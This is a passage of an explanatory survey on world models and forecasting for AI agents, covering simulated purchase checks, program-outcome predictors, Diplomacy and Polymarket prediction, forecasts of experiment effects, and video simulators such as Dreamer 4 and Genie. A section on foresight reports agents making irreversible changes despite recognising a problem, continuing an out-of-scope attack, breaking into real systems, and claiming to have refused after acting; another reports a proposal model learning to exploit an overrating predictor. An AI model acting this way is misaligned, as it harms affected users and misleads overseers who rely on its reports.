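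The ratio is more evidence that exact match is too strict. If the WebShop model gets 79% of responses exactly right and its errors are independent, it would get five in a row right only 31% of the time. Yet the replayed plans kept two thirds of the real success rate, so many of the mismatches must have been harmless.

Even when the ratio is good, the world model may be wrong about whether a particular plan will work. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, every task succeeded in the simulated TextWorld, but only 69% of those plans worked when replayed in the real environment. The same agent succeeded 97% of the time when it worked directly in the real environment. The ratio also compares totals, so it can equal 1 even if the replayed plans and the direct attempts succeeded on different tasks.

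The world model had learned from GPT-4o's runs and was less reliable for agents that behaved differently. In SciWorld, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when the world model was trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs. It rose to 0.81 when the model was trained on 1,000 runs from each of four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's runs probably contain few of the mistakes a weaker agent makes, just as the shortest taxi routes contained few wrong turns.

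### Checking a purchase before making it

An agent in WebShop cannot undo a purchase, which ends the task, so the researchers had agents simulate the purchase first. If the world model predicted success, the agent bought the product, and otherwise it kept shopping.

With up to two checks per task, the success rate rose for all seven agents. GPT-4-turbo gained the most, from 17.7% to 33.3%. The two strongest agents gained little, with GPT-5 going from 51.0% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61% to 62%. More checks did not reliably help. With up to 50, GPT-4-turbo fell back to 25.6% and GPT-5 to 51.5%, though GPT-4o kept improving. Li and colleagues think repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations where the model's forecasts are less accurate. Extra attempts also raise the chance of a mistaken approval, as they do with a guardrail.

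These figures measure how often agents bought the right item. They don't measure how many wrong purchases the checks prevented, which may matter more to users because buying the wrong jacket is worse than buying none.

### Predicting whether a program will run

Simulation saves the most when the real action is slow or expensive. For example, AI agents that do machine-learning research write a program, train a model with it, look at the score and revise the program. A single run can take hours, and many runs crash.

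In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the result of a program without running it. They trained it on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine-learning competitions, along with the result of running each one. More than half had crashed. The model takes as input the program, a summary of the data, the list of installed software and the time limit. It first predicts whether the program will finish or what kind of error will stop it. Then it predicts the text that will appear in the terminal and the program's score on validation data, which are held back from training.

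On 1,700 new programs for the same competitions, MLE-World's predicted terminal output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, according to an AI judge that nearly always agreed with people. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with no training on these records, matched it 41.1% of the time. MLE-World's predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78% of programs, but a typical score from earlier programs for the same competition would have been that close for 55%.

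The model predicted every syntax error, since these are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because it had to estimate the running time from the size of the program's model and data.

An agent using MLE-World writes four candidate programs at each step and uses the predictions to choose or combine them. It then has to decide whether to run the result. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its most likely outcome, such as a clean finish or a particular error. The agent runs the program for real if

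p < γ

where γ is a threshold. For predicted successes, Ko and colleagues set γ at 0.50. For predicted crashes they set it higher, at 0.83 in two of the five versions, because a program that crashes usually does so within seconds and the real error message helps to repair it. So if p is 0.6, those two versions would run a program expected to crash and skip one expected to finish. There are two exceptions. The agent always runs a program with a new best predicted score, since it needs a real score before submitting anything, and it never runs one that it expects to time out.

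This rule cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, compared with using the predictions but running every chosen program. Results stayed about the same or improved slightly. Without MLE-World, the agent reached the 45th percentile of the competition leaderboards on average. With predictions and the threshold rule, the five versions reached between the 48th and 55th. Each version had only three runs per competition, so the time saved is better established than the improvement in rank.

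MLE-World also had an advantage in the comparison, because the ordinary agent had no access to the half million earlier runs. On three competitions left out of training, the model's accuracy fell to 53%, compared with 42% for DeepSeek. MLE-World is therefore most useful to an organisation that has already run many similar programs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) also found that records of past experiments can improve predictions more than switching language models or allowing longer reasoning.

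A model that is accurate on past programs may become less accurate once an agent learns from its predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol estimate how much a proposed change would improve the training of a small language model. They used these estimates as the reward for training a second model to propose changes. GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time early on, but only 37% of the time after 128 training steps, which is below chance.

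GPT-6 Sol had not changed, but the second model had learned to make the kinds of proposal that GPT-6 Sol overrated. One was a change to the optimiser for NanoChat, a family of small models. GPT-6 Sol predicted that the change would help, but it made the result worse in a real run. The controller in the Doom experiment exploited its world model in much the same way.

The researchers fixed this by periodically pausing to run the proposals with the highest predicted gains and giving GPT-6 Sol the results. With this change, accuracy at step 128 was 61%. Running randomly chosen proposals instead improved the models less, probably because random choices often miss the errors that training is about to reinforce.

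### Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions

Instead of using a separate predictor, a developer can train the agent to predict the results of its own actions. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, did this mainly for molecule design. Their agent proposes a molecule, predicts its properties and then receives the real values from an automated evaluator. The reward for each step is

r = (1 − α) × s + α × (1 − D)

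where s is the molecule's score, D is the size of the prediction error and α sets how much accuracy counts. If α were 1, the agent could earn full reward by proposing molecules whose properties are easy to predict, however useless they were.

With 3,000 evaluations, an agent based on Qwen3-8B that made no predictions found molecules with an average best score of 4.07. Having the same agent predict before each evaluation, without extra training, raised the score to 4.33. The full system, which adds reinforcement learning with the reward above, reached 4.39. Most of the improvement came from making predictions. The benefit of training on their errors is uncertain, because the extra gain of 0.06 is smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.1) and the experiment didn't include the same reinforcement learning without the accuracy term. In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, the system scored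 44, compared with 30 without prediction.

Making a prediction may help an untrained agent reject bad options, but it may also just remind the agent of what it already knows. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household and concluded that much of the benefit of imagining outcomes comes from restating known facts at the moment of choice. A note that recalls the history takes less compute and can provide part of the same benefit. The paper recommends comparing each world model with a placebo and with the true next state. Without these comparisons, a higher success rate does not show that the agent's forecasts were accurate.

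### Foreseeing an effect and acting on it

An agent that can predict the effects of an action may not do so before acting. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents seldom consulted a world model, even when doing so would have improved their forecasts. The WebShop agents checked their purchases because the researchers built the check into the procedure, and LawZero's guardrail would build in a check in the same way.

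Often the agent doesn't need a simulation, because it could look up the relevant facts. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests to change records. In tasks that depended on which record the user meant, agents that had not opened the relevant record went ahead with the change 55 percentage points more often than agents that could see its contents. The agents that had not opened the record would probably have held back if they had.

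The result was different when other items depended on the record to be changed. On average, seeing those items made agents only 6 points less likely to make the change, though the difference reached 35 points in some versions of the task. In these cases, a better forecast would often not have changed what the agents did, because they already had the information and acted anyway.

Some agents mention a problem only after they have acted. In one set of runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned a second matching record 63% of the time. A late warning like this shows that the agent could recognise the problem, but not that it had done so before acting. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

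This makes real accidents hard to diagnose from the outcome alone. The agent failed to predict the result if it expected a different one and would have stopped had it known the true one. If it expected the harm, or knew that it had no permission, and continued, it acted with disregard. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list may not have foreseen that it could not put the person back. The OpenAI agent that wrote "We should continue" had already recognized that the attack was out of scope.

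In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that Claude models which broke into real systems during tests had tended to discount evidence that their environment was real. When the company reran one case with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

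The agent forecasts wrongly when it discounts evidence, but it may discount evidence because it is pursuing its task, not because it lacks knowledge. If so, training it on more examples of what its actions do may not help, because it could keep explaining away any obstacle to its goal. A separate predictor like LawZero's might assess the evidence with less bias, but it would still need the power to block the action, since clearer evidence alone did not stop the agent.

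Investigators can often tell these causes apart by replaying the run from just before the harmful step and giving the agent a correct forecast. If it now stops, it either did not know what the step would do or did not check, and asking it for a forecast in a separate run can show which. If it acknowledges the forecast and goes ahead, the developer has to change what the agent is willing or permitted to do. The agent's stated reasons are weaker evidence, because models do not always write down everything that influences their choices.

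## Predicting outcomes that depend on other people

A doctor can prescribe the right drug, and the patient may still skip half the doses. Outcomes like this are harder to predict than those in the last section's text environments, where nothing happens until the agent acts. Other people act at the same time as the agent, often for reasons that aren't recorded.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, call such settings event worlds and split the prediction into two parts. If h is the record so far, a is the agent's action and b stands for everything the others do, then

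p(outcome | h, a) = Σ p(b | h, a) × p(outcome | h, a, b)

where the sum runs over every possible b. The first factor predicts the other people, and the second predicts how the world responds to everybody's actions together.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. If two equally strong armies try to enter the same province, neither gets in. Suppose France sends an army into Belgium, and there is a 40% chance that Germany does the same. France then takes Belgium with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60%. The rules determine the 1 and the 0, so all the uncertainty is about what Germany will do. The game record contains Germany's past moves but not its intentions.

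### Diplomacy with and without the other players' orders

Ni and colleagues started from 33,279 online Diplomacy games played without negotiation. They replayed the games in a program that applies the rules and kept the 99.7% that it reproduced exactly. They also used 79 million orders from 4,176 markets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. A share's price is between 0 and 1 and serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

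Each model made two kinds of prediction, one given everyone's orders and one given only the agent's own. In Diplomacy, it predicted the whole next board. On Polymarket, it predicted whether the price would fall, stay the same or rise, usually over the next hour. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen models on 20,000 examples from each world and gave the GPT-6 models only instructions.

| Predictor | Diplomacy, all orders | Diplomacy, own orders only | Polymarket, all orders | Polymarket, own orders only |
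|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7% | 20.1% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Assume every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% | – | – |
| LightGBM (conventional statistical model) | – | – | 68.8% | 61.4% |

A model that is given all the orders in the Diplomacy task only has to apply the rules, which it can learn from examples. With the number of examples raised to 320,000, Qwen3-8B got 93.8% of boards right. When given only its own orders, the same model got 24.4% right.

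When models weren't given the other players' orders, almost all the boards they predicted correctly came from phases in which units retreat or players add and remove units. In movement phases, where units from different countries can clash, no model beat the 1.9% accuracy of a rule that carries out the agent's own orders and leaves other countries' units in place.

An exact match is a strict standard. If the opponents have 20 units and a model independently predicts each order correctly 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. But a more lenient measure, which scores each unit separately, gives similar results. Qwen3-8B scored 84.3 out of 100 when given only its own orders and 97.7 when given all the orders. A forecast that nothing on the board would change scored 81.5.

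Larger models and longer histories helped little. GPT-6 Sol improved from 7.5% to at most 11.9% when it could also see earlier phases. It reached 17.1% when it first predicted the other players' orders and a program then applied the rules. Even DipNet, a program trained on many more human games to imitate the players, reached only 24.7% when it supplied the missing orders. Some of the remaining error may therefore be unavoidable, because nobody could infer the players' intentions from the record. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or the leading Claude models, which might do better.

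### Plans that fail against real opponents

Ni and colleagues tested whether the predictions were good enough for planning by having an agent play Diplomacy against six DipNet opponents. The agent played once in the real game program and once inside each language model, and the researchers then replayed its simulated orders in the real program. When GPT-6 Sol and the fine-tuned models weren't given the other players' orders, plans made inside them succeeded more often in simulation than plans made in the real program did, but they succeeded far less often on replay.

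One likely reason is that each model predicts a single board. In the Belgium example, success is the likeliest result, so such a model would show France succeeding every time. A plan that needs three such moves, each with an independent 60% chance of success, works only 22% of the time, although the model would show every move succeeding. Ni and colleagues recommend that planners consider a range of possible actions by others instead of one forecast.

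Choosing among several options makes the optimism worse. When an agent picked the best of ten candidate moves using a model that was given the other players' orders, it chose nearly as well as it did with the real game program. Without those orders, the agent picked the moves that the model overrated most, so the predicted benefit kept growing with the number of candidates, but the moves brought almost no actual benefit.

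The models also had trouble comparing two actions. The researchers sometimes replaced the agent's orders with different ones that led to exactly the same board. Qwen3-8B wrongly predicted a difference in 60% of these cases without the other players' orders, and in 29% with them. Without those orders, it seems to have predicted different opponent moves for each option. A fair comparison has to hold the opponents' orders fixed, because orders are secret and opponents cannot react to the agent's choice in that round. GPT-6 Sol did worse with the other players' orders, predicting a false difference in 83% of cases, compared with 40% without them.

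### Why the gap is smaller on Polymarket

On Polymarket, hiding the other traders' orders lowered the scores of GPT-6 Sol and the fine-tuned models by only about five or six percentage points. In many of the test cases, the agent had just placed a large order, which could move the price by itself. Knowing the other traders' orders hardly helped in those cases, but it helped substantially when the agent did nothing.

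The full set of orders is also less informative than in Diplomacy, because each trade uses up offers already waiting in the market's order book, and the records do not show those offers. The same purchase can therefore move the price a lot or not at all. So the smaller gap does not mean that the models predicted traders' behavior better than they predicted Diplomacy players' behavior.

A correct forecast on Polymarket also does not show that a model knows the effect of a trade. Suppose a trader reads good news and buys, and the price rises because other traders have read the same news. A model trained on records of such trades will associate large purchases with rising prices, but the price may barely move when an agent buys without any news. The news is a confounder, like the severity of illness in the hospital ward. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their Polymarket data establish only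 associations.

### Predicting the results of experiments on people

An experiment with thousands of participants is easier to forecast in one respect, because the forecaster has to predict only an average. Individual people remain hard to predict. Toubia (2025) reports that "digital twins", language models given detailed information about particular people, matched those people's answers with 75% accuracy. Models given only a person's demographics did just as well.

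*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message and others do not, and everyone then answers the same questions. GPT-4 simulated the answers of people in each group, and the difference between the groups' simulated answers was its predicted effect.

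GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain it. The correlation was lower for 606 effects from 15 very large studies, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

A high correlation means that GPT-4 could predict which treatments would work better, but its predicted effects were around twice the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary. That error wouldn't matter much for choosing between two messages, but it could mislead someone deciding whether a campaign was worth its cost. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone.

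In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4 on trials of economic interventions. The models read each study's registered plan and predicted the size of each effect without internet access. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD), a unit that makes different outcomes comparable.

On 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time.

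Vivalt took unusual care to exclude results the models might have seen. The study used only papers that appeared after the model's training data ended, and Vivalt searched talks, abstracts and news stories for earlier disclosures of the results. Vivalt also prompted the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled some from papers that had already been excluded, but none from the papers in the study. The models still beat the average-effect benchmark when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had predicted best.

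The sampled questions may still be easier to predict than typical policy questions. Studies with detailed plans are overrepresented, and only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from those plans passed the matching and screening. An error of 0.053 SD can also matter in practice. It equals about 2.4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that 70% of people choose, and many useful interventions change behaviour by little more than that.

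### Matching behaviour without predicting the effect

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and four open models on two trials, one in rural Ghana and one that paid Swedes 200 kronor for getting vaccinated against COVID-19. Among the Swedish participants set aside for testing, the payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. After training on related trials and surveys, the four open models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

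The researchers then trained fresh copies of these models on a pilot sample, a fifth of the trial's participants. These copies predicted vaccination rates well, but they estimated the effect of the payment at only 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the pilot's figure of 1.6. They had reproduced the sample, including its random errors. GPT-4o's estimate of 4.2 points matches the published result, but that result may have been in its training data.

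The trial was too small to judge the pilot-trained models, so this is weaker evidence against them than it sounds. Their typical error across the five Swedish treatments was 2.3 to 3.0 points, while predicting no effect gave an error of 2.3. Chance variation in the human data could produce an error of up to 3.5, so even a model that predicted the true effects exactly might have scored no better.

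Other studies report encouraging results that are hard to interpret. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But the experiments came from well-known economics papers that could have been in the models' training data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, found that training on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments improved predictions in entirely new studies. However, predicting the distribution of people's answers is different from predicting how a treatment changes them, as the Swedish models showed.

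Predicting the results of group experiments again requires modelling how people interact. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among equals and between leaders and advisers about foreign-policy decisions. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time.

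Forecasts of policy changes are harder still to score because there is often no unaffected group to compare against. *No Note Is an Island* (2026), a study of a fact-checking programme on the Chinese platform Weibo, asks language models and 12 people to forecast the effects of five rule changes. It calculates each change's effect by comparing later activity with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without the change. If that estimate is wrong, a good forecast can be marked as a mistake.

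### Forecasting an event and forecasting an effect

Language models are also close to the best human forecasters at predicting events. The main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark in which forecasters give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as economics and conflict. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

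Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes this. In Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gave Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. The Brier score is the average of

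(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. On a different leaderboard, FutureEval, professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, so much of both sides' scores may come from it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price by August.

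These questions are about what will happen, not what would happen if somebody acted. A forecaster can be excellent at predicting the first and poor at predicting the second, and the Brier score would barely show it. Suppose 75% of people who receive a payment get vaccinated, and 70% would have done so without it. A forecaster who predicts 75% for paid people scores 0.1875 on average. One who wrongly thinks the payment has no effect, and so predicts 70%, scores 0.1900, only 0.0025 worse.

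*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models separately on ordinary forecasts and on predicting the effects of interventions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations compete. The true effect of an intervention is known because the game can be run both with and without it. Most of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance but estimated their size poorly. The models that were best at ordinary forecasts were not consistently the best at predicting effects.

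### Forecasts that change behaviour

Publishing a forecast is an action that people may respond to. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made reliable economic forecasts impossible, according to *Performative Prediction* (2023). If an authoritative forecast of a recession leads companies to cut investment, it helps cause the recession. A traffic forecast can prevent the jam it predicts by leading drivers to avoid that road.

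Later scholars replied that a forecaster can take the response into account. Suppose the chance of a jam after a published forecast p is

g(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If the forecaster publishes 90%, so many drivers stay away that the chance of a jam falls to 36%. But a forecast of 56.25% produces a 56.25% chance. A matching forecast like this always exists if g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the chance of a jam. It may not exist if all drivers change route as soon as the forecast passes 50%.

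*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are possible no matter how people respond to them. Predictions count as accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish them from real outcomes. But Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable, like the forecast that starts a bank run in LawZero's example.

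To choose well among accurate forecasts, the forecaster needs to know g, and finding g is a causal problem. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a prediction as an intervention and gives the example of the property website Zillow, whose published estimates influence what houses sell for. If a website always calculates its estimates in the same way from the same features, houses that share those features get the same estimate. Nobody can tell from its records alone how much of the sale price came from the house and how much from the estimate. The website's owner could find out by varying the estimates at random, but would have to give some sellers figures the owner believed were wrong.

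## How well simulators learned from video predict the physical world

A published forecast doesn't change how a cup behaves, so in that respect objects are easier to predict than people. But people rarely write down how a cup slides or tips when a robot pushes it. Video shows this, and several companies now train simulators on video. The simulators' videos have come to look very realistic, but it is harder to test whether the objects in them move as they would in reality.

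### From one frame to the next

Most of these simulators repeat the same loop:

1. A network called the tokenizer compresses each video frame into a smaller set of numbers.
2. Another network, the dynamics model, takes the compressed frames so far and the latest action, and generates the next compressed frame.
3. The tokenizer turns that frame back into a picture for anyone who wants to watch.
4. The new frame joins the history, and the dynamics model uses it to generate the one after.

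Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model already worked roughly like this. Newer simulators usually generate each frame by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in several passes. If z is the real next frame in compressed form, the network sees

z(τ) = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

during training, along with the history and the action, and learns to recover z. The number τ varies from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished frame). When the network generates a new frame it starts at τ = 0, where it can only guess an average of the possible futures. With each pass the frame gets clearer and settles on one of them, so a falling pen falls in one direction instead of dissolving into a blur.

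Unlike a latent-space planner such as V-JEPA 2, a video simulator must keep enough information to redraw the whole image. But a person can watch its predictions and notice mistakes, and it can produce several different futures for the same action. Its output can also replace camera images, so any policy that acts on images can be trained inside it.

### Dreamer 4 and the diamonds

The best-documented case of such practice is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned the video game Minecraft, where players dig up blocks and craft them into tools, from 2,541 hours of recorded play that included every mouse movement and key press. It did not play the game itself until the final test.

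Its tokenizer has 400 million parameters and its dynamics model has 1.6 billion. Diffusion models typically need 64 or more passes per frame, which is too slow for this purpose. Cutting a standard model to four passes worsened its video realism score, where lower is better, from 306 to 875. Training the network to take larger steps brought the score back down to 329, and further changes reduced it to 57. The finished model generates 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

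Most internet video has no record of key presses, so the researchers also tested how many labelled actions the model needs. They trained it on all the video but included the actions for only part of the footage. They then scored its predictions against real recordings, on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

| Video with recorded actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
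|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only the game's main world, tested in its two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

A model can learn the range of things that might happen next from video without action labels. Labelled examples then teach it which key leads to which outcome. As with V-JEPA 2, a small amount of labelled data helped a lot, though the predictions in this test were only 16 frames (0.8 seconds) long. The model also needed video of the two other worlds, since predictions for those worlds were poor in an earlier experiment without it.

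### Practising inside the model

To turn the world model into an agent, Hafner and colleagues also trained it to predict what the recorded players did when pursuing each of 20 tasks and whether they succeeded. The agent then practised in rollouts simulated by the world model, each starting from a moment in the recordings. The policy chose actions, the world model generated the frames that followed, and the reward predictor marked successes. Reinforcement learning used these simulated results to improve the policy. A penalty kept the policy close to what the human players did, which also made it harder for the policy to exploit the model's mistakes as the Doom controller had.

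The researchers took two precautions against errors about cause and effect. They withheld the agent's task from the part of the network that predicts frames, because it might otherwise have learned that trees fall when players want wood, whatever keys they press. They also trained the frame predictions on ordinary play instead of the successful stretches they used for the policy, because a model trained mostly on successes predicts success too often.

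Another remaining source of confounding is Dreamer 4's short context, which covers only the last 9.6 seconds. A player may dig in a particular place because they saw a cave entrance a minute earlier. If the entrance is no longer in the model's context, the model could learn that digging tends to uncover caves.

The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found any diamonds. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on far more data, was trained to copy the same players and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 also did better after practicing in imagination than when it only copied players, and the gains were largest for the hardest items.

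Seven in a thousand is still a low rate, since experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The agent also had help with planning. In training, each reward counted for 0.3% less with every step of delay, so one that was 12 seconds away counted half and one that was a minute away hardly counted. To make up for this, the researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without any human data by playing the real game, although it had simpler controls for crafting. There is less reason to train an agent without real practice when practice is easy and safe, as it is in a video game.

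In a more direct test of the world model, a person tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the model generated the game from the player's mouse and keyboard input. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with five in Oasis and none in Lucid, two earlier Minecraft simulators. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, Oasis soon added large structures that nobody had built. People who place a few blocks usually go on to build something, so Oasis seems to have predicted what players tend to do instead of simulating what this player did. Dreamer 4 made subtler errors, mostly in the inventory, where items were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

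### Simulators that respond to actions and simulators that move a camera

Companies call many other systems world models, but these differ in what a user or an agent can control.

| System | Input | Does it predict the effects of an agent's actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | Movement, text descriptions of events | Mainly of moving around |
| Waymo World Model (February 2026) | Driving actions, road layout, text | Yes, for driving |
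| Atlas (September 2026) | Photographs or video, a camera path | No |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | Camera movement, text | Only of moving or of events described in words |
| Cosmos 3 Sim-Bimanual (November 2026) | 59 joint values of a robot | Yes |
| Cosmos 3 Sim-Transfer (November 2026) | Output of a physics simulator | No, the physics simulator does |

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt and lets the user move through it at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported in *Genie 3* that these worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes and that the model can retain what a place looked like for up to a minute. They also tested it with SIMA, an agent that pursued goals by sending movement commands. Agents could perform only a limited range of actions. Users could type in other changes, such as new weather or a new character, but the agent did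 not make these changes itself. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that Google had opened Genie 3 to some American subscribers in January 2026.

Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, added sound and was at first available only to selected testers, according to Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* contains demonstrations and a list of limitations but no scores. Objects can still change or drift, and a session lasts about a minute, shorter than with Genie 3.

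In one robot demonstration, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the video is being generated. This is a poor test of whether the plan would work, because a caption such as "the robot lifts the cup" already contains the result, and a simulator that follows instructions well will show the cup rising. With a motor command, the simulator would have to predict whether the grip holds.

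Waymo, the self-driving car company, adapted Genie 3 to produce matching camera and lidar data for driving simulations, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)*. In its announcement, Waymo described controls for the car's driving actions, which let engineers replay a scene and ask what would have happened if the car had driven differently. The simulator is meant for rare events, such as a tornado on the road, for which there is the least real footage to check it against.

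Nvidia launched Cosmos 3 in June 2026 to generate training data for robots and vehicles (PYMNTS, *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For*, 2026). In November, it added four models for interactive simulation (Nvidia, 2026). Two of them take opposite approaches, according to O'Shei's *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (2026). Sim-Bimanual predicts future frames directly from a robot's joint values. With Sim-Transfer, a conventional physics simulator computes the contacts between objects, and the network only makes the result look like camera footage.

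O'Shei considers the physics simulator far more reliable for testing robots than one learned from video, but cites no measurements. The claim is plausible for rigid objects of known shape and weight, but less so for a towel or a bag of rice, which are hard to describe in equations. Tasks involving such objects are a main reason for learning simulators from video.

Atlas, a model from the company World Labs, takes one or more photographs and a camera path and generates a video, up to a minute long, of what the camera would see. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports better 3D reconstructions than those of specialised models. In one example, the model generated an aerial view of a garden from a single photograph and invented the houses around it. When photographs of the cottage and the main house were added, it depicted the whole scene accurately. Such videos are useful for building a virtual copy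 of a room, but they do not show what would happen if somebody pushed the table.

### Tests of physical understanding

In early 2025 Motamed and colleagues published Physics-IQ, a benchmark of real experiments. They filmed 66 scenarios, such as a ball rolling into blocks or one liquid pouring into another, twice each and from three angles. A model receives the beginning of a video and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on how closely where, when and how much things move match the real video. A score of 100% means the prediction matches the real video as closely as two recordings of the same experiment match each other.

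The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored just under 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored 10%, although its videos looked the most real. A language model picking the fake from a pair of videos identified Sora's only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Sora, which received a single starting frame and so had no information about how fast anything was moving. VideoPoet could use several frames, and it scored about 20% with only one.

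These models are now old, and scores have risen. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 62.6% on the benchmark, about seven points above the previous best. Its method generates several candidate videos and uses V-JEPA 2, a predictive model that cannot generate images itself, to favour the more physically plausible ones.

Filmed experiments do not show whether a model has learned a law or only remembers similar videos. To test this, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used simple animations with exactly known laws in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. Balls moved at constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. The researchers trained video models of several sizes on up to three million clips and measured the error in the balls' speed.

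Within the range of speeds and sizes covered in training, the models were almost perfect. Outside that range, the error was roughly ten times as large or more, and neither a larger model nor more clips fixed it. If the training clips contained only slow and fast balls, a ball that started at medium speed tended to become slow or fast. Colour mattered more than shape. After training on balls of one colour and squares of another, a model given a ball in the squares' colour often turned it into a square. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general rule.

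The models did better with new combinations of familiar parts. In scenes with several kinds of objects, the share of videos that broke the laws of physics fell from 67% to 10% when the researchers increased the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60. This is encouraging for a company with huge amounts of video, since much of what looks new in daily life is a new arrangement of ordinary things. But the models learned only from animations, so the study doesn't show how far a simulator trained on millions of hours of real footage extrapolates.

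### Why a realistic picture can show the wrong motion

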